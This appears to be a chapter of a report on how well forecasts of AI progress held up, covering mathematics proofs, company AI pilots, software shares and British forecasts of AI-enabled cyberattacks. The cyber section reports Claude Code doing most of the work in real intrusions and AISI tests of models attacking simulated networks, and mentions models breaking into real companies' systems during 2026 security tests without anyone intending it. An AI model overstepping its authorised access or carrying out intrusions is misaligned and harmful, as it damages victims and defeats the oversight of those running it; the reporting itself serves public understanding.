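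The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, disputed how independent OpenAI's effort was. They had also used AI tools, so AI played a large part however people divide the credit.

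In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

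LEAP's rule for counting a problem as solved makes these forecasts harder to judge. The Clay Institute must recognize the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who predicted driverless rides, told FRI that this all but ruled out a solution by 2027, and he put the chance at 2%. He will almost certainly be right, although AI has already produced the proofs. The two-year wait also meant that a proof had to appear by the end of 2028 to count by 2030. If the panel's 20% is spread evenly over the time available, it implied about a 6% chance that a qualifying proof would appear within the first year.

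If the Clay Institute accepts either proof by 2030, that will favour an expert who gave this outcome a 50% chance over one who gave it 20% by a factor of 2.5, and over one who gave it 10% by a factor of 5. These ratios are moderate, and one question is not enough to decide whom to believe. A government that wanted to be ready for machines that could do research-level mathematics would still have had less time than the median forecast suggested, because it needed to know when the proofs would exist rather than when the prize would be paid.

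Mayland gave a 40% probability for 2030, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports suggested that it was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was hyperbole, and gave it considerable weight. Hassabis was off by about two months and apparently right about which problem would be solved, but a rival company solved it.

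### A share that looked like a probability

LEAP also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and used the figure to show that experts expect much less than the leaders of AI companies do.

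The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a probability P. If it happens, the expert thinks that a share a of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, that a share b will choose it anyway. The expected share is then

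aP + b(1 − P)

This equals P only if the panel will be unanimous and correct (a = 100% and b = 0%). If the expert expects a = 80% and b = 10%, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 19%. With a = 60% and b = 20%, the same answer corresponds to 7.5%. The institute changed its wording after readers pointed this out.

The scenarios were also hard to interpret. In the slow one, AI does about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots make coffee. Someone who expected AI to improve very little by 2030 had no better option. The 28% the panel gave to slow progress therefore combines forecasts of a near standstill with forecasts of a good deal of progress.

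### Forecasts that were too high

Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Most of the other dated claims that Murphy and colleagues collected from company leaders are still unresolved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. The mathematical results make these dates more plausible than they looked to most of the panel in 2025, but Amodei's claim covers nearly every kind of work, not just mathematics.

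LEAP's experts may prove too optimistic about driverless cars. They expected 20% of American ride-hailing trips to be driverless in 2030, while superforecasters expected 8%, which so far looks closer.

Many of the forecasts that were too high concern things that somebody has to build and pay for, such as hydrogen plants, carbon capture and fleets of cars, while those that were too low concern what a program can do on a test. Few questions have been settled, and the pattern has exceptions, since the 2016 forecasts for robots and games were also too high. But it still gives officials a reason to raise forecasts of AI's abilities without also raising forecasts of its spread.

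### Why some forecasts were too low

Some panel members cited failed predictions to explain why they expected less than company leaders did. One expert called a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code, "a fantastic dud". Another recalled that Musk had talked about autonomous driving for ages and that "it's always been worse in the end than he said". These comments are direct evidence that past hype lowers some people's forecasts.

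The comments do not show that past hype lowered forecasts too much, since it is sensible to discount Musk's next date after he has missed several. They are also a small selection from more than 600,000 words by experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues do not report how many people mentioned past hype, or whether those people gave lower forecasts than others. Forecasters may also have chosen a number first and written their reasons afterward to justify it.

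Other experts gave reasons unrelated to broken promises. One wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another argued that when AI speeds up one part of the economy, the parts it can't do become bottlenecks, as the Suez Canal would if world shipping suddenly grew. These are good arguments about adoption, but the scenario question was explicitly about capability. Experts who used them to answer it may have given too low a number even if they were right about how slowly AI would be adopted.

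The timing also counts against hype as the main cause. The largest underestimates in the 2022 tournament came before ChatGPT and the bold claims that followed it. Forecasters could have been reacting to driverless cars or older disappointments, but there had been much less hype about language models by then. People in the industry also made low forecasts, not just outsiders tired of its promises. Murphy and colleagues found hardly any difference between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people who work in industry. A week before OpenAI's model solved a Millennium Prize problem, Brown and his colleagues there did not expect it to solve any, though they had good reason to believe in it.

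Superforecasters' general caution explains some of the difference between their forecasts and the experts'. They earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, where the safest guess is usually no change. In the tournament they expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, so they were less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. When LEAP's superforecasters and experts disagreed in the first three surveys, the superforecasters expected less progress 86% of the time. But caution can't explain the errors both groups shared, because cautious people would not have overestimated green hydrogen.

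By spring 2026 the superforecasters no longer looked so cautious, probably because they had seen how their earlier forecasts turned out. They expected both the eight-hour time horizon and AGI sooner than the experts did, with AGI arriving in 2047 rather than 2050.

A third explanation is that people project exponential growth as if it were linear. The AI Impacts surveys offer some support. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level ability since they joined it. At a constant rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, but when asked directly, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 24 years. Most also said that progress in their area had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. The comparison is rough because half of all areas could reach human level while the rest remained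 far behind.

The time-horizon forecasts suggest a different error. The panel's figure for the end of 2026 already assumed doubling, and its date for an eight-hour time horizon was later than even linear growth would give. These forecasters understood the curve and expected it to flatten. Trends do flatten, and from the 1950s onwards people who predicted otherwise about AI were often wrong. But a forecaster who expects every year that the flattening will begin the next year will guess too low for as long as the trend lasts. Memories of earlier disappointments may be one reason people expect AI to slow down, so past hype could influence even forecasters who never mention it. The written reasons that Murphy and colleagues published don't show whether it did.

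A direct test of overcorrection would compare the same people's answers to the same forecasting question before and after a prominent failure. LEAP unintentionally came close to this when it asked how important AI would be to society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025, around the time of GPT-5's poor reception, and again in April and May 2026. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

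The second survey came after the release of several much stronger models, so it can't show whether confidence dipped in autumn 2025 and then recovered. If confidence did dip, the dip had gone within nine months. Forecasters who answer a survey every month have more chances to recover from a disappointment than a ministry that has already closed a programme.

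## Company AI projects after the failure reports of 2025

Within two weeks of GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots (small trials of programs that produce text, images or code) were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the NANDA initiative at the MIT Media Lab. According to Fortune (2025), investors took it as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold shares, though the research did not quite support that reading. Managers deciding what to spend on AI in 2026 saw the same coverage.

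### The 95% figure

NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The Fortune story quoted in beSpacific's *MIT report* instead gives the figures as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The researchers counted a project as successful if it went beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and they measured its financial return six months after the pilot.

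The 95% figure fits organisations better than pilots. In NANDA's breakdown, 60% of organisations had looked into AI systems built for a particular task, 20% had tried one, and 5% had put one into lasting use. On these numbers, 25% of the organisations that tried a system succeeded, so 75% of pilots failed. The report's summary also applied the 5% to pilots, which helps to explain the headline. About 40% of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

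Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with either rate. Systems developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, and systems built in-house about 33%. Any average of the two would fall between those figures, above both 5% and 25%. The researchers acknowledged that definitions of success varied between organisations. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations they interviewed, it represents about three of them, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

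Some companies in the report saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. By the cost-loss rule, even a 5% chance of saving $2 million justifies a pilot that costs less than $100,000.

NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The report urged companies to buy systems that learn from their users, warned that time was running out, and named NANDA's own framework as one that would help. The researchers therefore had an interest in showing that existing tools did not work, but they did not advise anyone to give up on AI.

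In August 2025, a manager who had read the whole report could reasonably have postponed an expensive in-house system and kept paying for the chatbots staff already used, but cancelling every AI project would have been an overcorrection.

### Abandoned projects and the hype cycle

Better surveys also found disappointment. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17% a year earlier. These figures are hard to interpret because companies that experiment more also abandon more. For example, a company that abandons eight of its ten projects still has more working AI than one that tries a single project and keeps it.

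Many managers interpreted such results using the research company Gartner's hype cycle. In this curve, expectations of a new technology rise to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", fall into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a "Plateau of Productivity". BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI was in the trough in that year's chart, and Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak.

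Gartner presents the hype cycle as a view of how a technology "will evolve over time". It produces more than 130 hype cycle charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to its article *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. The evidence that technologies usually follow the curve is weak. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts for emerging technologies since 2000 and found that more than 50 technologies had appeared for only one year, while only a handful had completed the whole curve. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never leave it.

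Gartner's analysts also place each technology on the curve by judgement, so it is hard to show that any placement was wrong. A manager who learned in 2025 that generative AI was in the trough knew that other people were disappointed, but had no good reason to expect either a recovery or a collapse.

### Did firms cut back?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes fell from 14% in June 2025 to 12% in September. Gizmodo reported this as the largest drop since the survey began in 2023, although use rose slightly among smaller firms.

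This decline began before the 95% headlines appeared, so they cannot have started it. Each figure is also an average of six surveys, as Willison (2026) points out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, so the figures for early September mostly reflect answers from before the headlines. Among firms of all sizes, AI use rose 68% in the year to September 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

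In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function, so more firms could answer yes. The results before and after the change are not comparable, and the break in the data, which includes that autumn's government shutdown, covers the months when a retreat from AI by large firms would have been most visible. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results for all firms under the new question.

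| Two weeks ending | US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 9 August 2026 | 22.4% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |

The share of firms using AI barely changed over the winter, so some firms may have paused, but only briefly. Among large firms, AI use rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, by Willison's calculation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant growth among firms with fewer than 20 employees up to May, but by October 23.3% of firms with one to four employees were using AI. The Federal Reserve reports that over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. By late June, 21.7% were using it, so firms largely carried out their plans.

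These rates show little about how much a firm uses AI. A company that cancels nine out of ten AI projects still counts as an AI user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a longer version of the Census survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Surveys of executives show a similar gap between how many use AI regularly and how much time they spend using it. Wharton Human-AI Research's *GenAI in the Enterprise* reports that the share of executives using generative AI daily rose from about 10% in 2023 to nearly 50% in 2025. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that those who used AI regularly averaged only an hour and a half a week.

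Most organisations in the Deloitte survey planned to invest more in 2026, so spending does not suggest a general retreat either. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta eased pressure on employees to use AI, and attributes this to high costs and small efficiency gains. The small gains were disappointing, but the costs came from heavy use. Uber, for example, spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year.

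Hamel and Zanini also cite a UBS survey from early 2025 in which 84% of firms expected to be using AI "in production at scale" within a year. In March 2026 only 19% were. Yet Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The two surveys covered different companies, but together they suggest that businesses as a group had lost little faith in AI.

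### The fall in software shares

In early February 2026, investors in software companies became afraid that AI would work well enough to hurt those companies. Anthropic had added industry-specific plug-ins to Claude Cowork, a version of its coding agent for office work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, describes a panic that such tools would make traditional business software obsolete. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* cites Reuters figures that American software and services shares lost $830 billion over six days. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% in one day.

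The plug-ins triggered the sell-off, but software shares had already been falling for months. Salesforce was down about 45% over twelve months, according to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026). Cowork had been available to some subscribers since mid-January, so investors were reacting partly to a capability they could have tested weeks earlier.

Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by S&P Global, called the fears "extremely overblown", saying many customers would not put their data at risk by switching. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that later in February, software shares recovered a little when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the companies whose shares had fallen.

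Within six months, investors had sold AI shares because AI seemed to be failing inside companies, and then software shares because AI seemed about to succeed there. Some of these investors probably underestimated AI in 2025. But share prices reflect guesses about future profits, so the fall in software shares does not show that software companies had lost customers. The fall also hurt companies that sell software, whereas the 95% figure was about companies that buy it. A buyer that had postponed its AI project lost nothing when its supplier's shares fell. A firm renewing its software in February 2026 had good reason to sign for one year instead of five, but little reason to replace the software at once.

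### More code, few extra releases

Hamel and Zanini doubted that language models could solve important research problems, but the Navier–Stokes proof made that doubt outdated within two months. Their argument about business results has held up better. The best evidence for it comes from programming, where AI's abilities are least disputed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as a person types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and released 30%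 more finished versions.

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because only the first figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software. Without these agents, commits rose 140%.

The researchers' explanation is that human work at the later stages, such as checking changes and preparing a release, limits the whole process. In their model each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. With both set to 1 before AI and given equal weight (a simplification), the output of one stage is

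Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes for each other. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, tripling it by 24%, and an unlimited supply by only 26%. Doubling both H and the code doubles output. A manager who looked only at releases would therefore underestimate what the tools can do, and might not notice that the company was short of reviewers.

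Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The study does not cover software that companies write for business customers or for themselves, where most firms in the NANDA report would have looked for gains.

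*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues check before adding it. Among the 802 developers studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes were also larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

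It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, was a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these understate an effect that grows with use. The company set no limit on AI use, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average. Its monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

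The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up. But the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Although automated reviewers covered much of the difference, some faults may have gone unnoticed because people checked fewer changes.

### The cost of waiting

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu told Tech Monitor that companies should "wait and see what mistakes other people are making with this technology". Waiting had done most businesses little harm by early 2026. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years, so few firms can have fallen far behind a competitor by waiting. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three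 years.

Software companies had more to lose by waiting. If the gain was anywhere near 46%, a company that waited a year lost a good deal of work, even if only part of it would have reached customers. A latecomer could catch up fairly quickly, since the average developer in He and colleagues' study was producing about 30% more after three months of AI use. But buying the tools was not enough, because light users gained nothing. The heaviest users tripled their output, although some of them may have been unusually productive even without AI.

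By autumn 2026 a software company had good reason to pay for AI coding tools and to spend more on reviewing their output. Other firms could still defend a cautious budget, provided they repeated their tests. A sensible decision can become a mistake if nobody revisits it, as Troike complained about machine translation in 1976. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, so a trial from that August would soon have been out of date. The company did not meet its target until the tenth month, so a review after six months, the interval NANDA used, would have shown it falling short.

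## Official forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

AI can also surprise an institution that never became skeptical of it. The British government published two forecasts of how AI would change cyberattacks, in January 2024 and May 2025, using terms that stand for ranges of probability. Both came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which draws on secret as well as public information.

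Nothing suggests that the NCSC was reacting against hype, so if its forecasts were too low, an earlier failed prediction was probably not the reason. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in his first major speech, in December 2024, that people widely underestimated the risk, according to an NCSC announcement at the time. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 forecast, called it a declassified intelligence assessment and said AI would make attacks more frequent and more intense, according to Tech Monitor.

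### What "unlikely" means

British intelligence analysts choose from seven terms, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) translates into approximate probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
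| Almost certain | 95% or more |

On this scale, an unlikely event has about a 30% chance of happening, although in ordinary speech people often call something unlikely to dismiss it. By the cost-loss rule, even a 25% chance justifies any preparation that costs less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent.

Terms such as "likely" easily lose their defined meaning when other people repeat them. In June 2026, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In July, the government told Parliament that the NCSC considered such attacks highly likely, according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). An outsider can't tell whether the NCSC raised its estimate or someone used "likely" in its everyday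 sense.

Analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence and how fast the subject is changing. The NCSC did not publish these ratings with either of its AI forecasts.

### The two assessments

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by helping attackers research targets, write convincing fake emails and sort stolen data. It expected AI to help much less with technical work. Even the most capable states would get only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after breaking in, and novices would get none. Finding software flaws would still depend on human experts, and the NCSC considered more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025.

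In making these judgements, the NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". It wanted to keep that assumption under review because a breakthrough could change how attackers found and exploited unknown flaws.

In May 2025, the NCSC forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that finding and exploiting flaws was highly likely to be the most significant use of AI in cyberattacks. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and the agency said AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve.

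The most important forecast in the NCSC's 2025 assessment was that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was unlikely "to 2027". The NCSC then wrote, without qualification, that skilled people would need to stay involved. The two statements don't quite match, because "unlikely" on the NCSC's probability scale still means a 25% to 35% chance. The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on the same scale means better than even odds.

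### Intrusions run largely by AI

Evidence of automated attacks appeared within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November it described an espionage campaign in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, including moving through victims' networks, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

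People stayed involved, as the NCSC had forecast six months earlier. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its results. But an agent that did most of the work inside a network gave a capable state much more than minimal help. The percentages come from Anthropic's own investigation of misuse of its product, and outsiders could not easily check them.

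### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose time horizon came close to the expert panel's year-end forecast within weeks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. People disagreed about how much of this was marketing, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments wanted an independent check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had early access and could compare Mythos with older models because it had tracked AI's cyber capabilities since 2023.

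AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks of this kind, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level tasks.

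The other kind simulates a whole attack. One simulation has 32 steps, from first studying a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Results were still improving when AISI reached its computing limit, so more computing would probably have raised them further.

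However, AISI's simulated company was an easy target, with no defenders and few security tools, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the office systems that came first.

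That limit lasted about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company simulation in six of ten, up from three. The increase on the company simulation is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. Finishing the industrial simulation is better evidence, because no model had done so before. According to The Decoder, the results differed so much from earlier trends that forecasting became unreliable.

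Software developers tested whether Mythos could find previously unknown flaws. Results varied widely, judging by *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, an annotated list of writing on the model. The developers of the Firefox browser dealt with more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous fifteen months combined. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced one vulnerability. The number of flaws a model finds depends partly on how many earlier checks missed, so a low count for one program does not show that the model is weak.

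### Attacks in autumn 2026

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber operations within months, not years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in late September, reported that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. British officials had still not seen one on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

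Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The earlier statement compared attacks with the enormous growth in newly found flaws, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The NCSC attributes the rise to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks took services offline, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

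These attacks differed from those people had feared in April. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

The NCSC's yearly totals don't rise steadily either. The 2026 figures are from Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, and the others are from the agency's earlier reviews.

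| Year to August | Attacks reported | Cases needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in the year when Anthropic reported the Chinese campaign and released Mythos to selected partners. The count depends on the agency's judgment of which incidents qualify, omits those that victims do not report, and ends just before the September rise. Even so, people who expected AI to produce a wave of serious attacks on Britain by the summer of 2026 were too alarmed.

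### Were the forecasts right?

The verdicts below use evidence available by early December 2026.

| Forecast | NCSC's term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Undecided |
| 2024: AI contributes to ransomware within two years | Likely | Right |
| 2024: more advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Right: none known |
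| 2024: AI gives little or no help in moving through networks | None given | Wrong |
| 2025: attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Right on frequency, undecided on intensity |
| 2025: finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant development | Highly likely | Right |
| 2025: AI improves existing methods and does not create new ones | Highly likely | Right |
| 2025: more kinds of attacker gain access to AI tools | Highly likely | Right |
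| 2025: attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner | Almost certain | Undecided |
| 2025: a gap opens between well-defended systems and the rest | Almost certain | Undecided |
| 2025: critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 | Realistic possibility | Undecided |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Undecided |
| 2025: technical surprise | Likely | Right |

The NCSC deserves less credit than its number of correct forecasts suggests. Several of them follow from one sound judgement, that attackers would use AI to do familiar things faster. The forecast of a technical surprise was easy to meet because almost any unexpected result would have counted. The 2024 forecast of more attacks remains undecided because nobody knows how many there would have been without AI. Serious incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025, but the NCSC's totals do not show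 which attacks used AI.

The forecast about fully automated attacks is undecided partly because of its wording. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, and "development" could mean building a system that can carry out such attacks or using one against a real victim. The attack must also be advanced to count. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems without anyone intending it. Those intrusions needed little human help, but Martin notes that most used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

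Tests have since come closer to the attacks in the forecast. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The NCSC's own post was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If "development" refers to capability, the event the NCSC called unlikely has probably happened or is very close. Nobody has publicly reported a hostile group doing the same against a well-defended target.

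If somebody does so before the deadline, that alone won't make the forecast unreasonable, because the NCSC allowed up to a 35% chance of it. A change in the measured trend is better evidence of underestimation. AISI had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to the AI news site tokenfeed. Between May 2025 and the end of 2026, capabilities would grow about sixfold at the slower rate and nineteenfold at the faster one. A forecaster who took AI seriously and extended the earlier trend could therefore still have greatly underestimated its progress.

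The NCSC now has forecasts that run to 2028, and none has been resolved yet. Its latest assessment is *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In its annual review, the agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it still thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want.

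### The British response

Britain had made some preparations before Mythos appeared. AISI already had its tests, and the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme helped organisations put basic protections in place. Financial regulators had done more. Since 2014 the Bank of England has overseen tests in which hired specialists imitate real attackers against banks' live systems. Since March 2025 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority have required banks and insurers to be able to keep important services running through severe disruption. These rules covered all kinds of cyberattack, so they did not depend on a forecast about AI.

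After Mythos, AISI and the NCSC published joint advice on preparing for advanced models. Martin lists the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, among the authorities who voiced concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes agencies. The board's chair is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England.

The government also began using AI to search its own networks for weaknesses. It planned a four-week trial, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Martin reports that the government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. Officials also plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure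 products cause. (The US government went further and restricted the models themselves.)

It is unclear how soon AI will help defenders as much as attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The annual review argues that defenders have an underlying advantage because they control the systems and can change them, but that they will keep it only if they invest.

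The two new projects cost £130 million. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research, so the projects would pay for themselves by preventing 0.9% of one year's losses. The same spending would have been easy to justify in May 2025, given the NCSC's estimate of a 25% to 35% chance of fully automated advanced attacks.

Commercial incentives explain Britain's weak defences better than disbelief in AI does. In 2025 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote that people knew how to build secure products but that companies had too little financial reason to build or buy them. Horne also complained in 2026 about firms that kept outdated systems running to save money. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including fake emails and the misuse of valid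 accounts.

After testing Mythos, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems properly and keep good logs. Organisations already needed to do all of this in 2024. A company that put off this work when the NCSC called more attacks almost certain would probably still have put it off even if the agency had rated fully automated attacks 60% likely instead of 30%.

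## The US administration from the GPT-5 disappointment to the 2026 model controls

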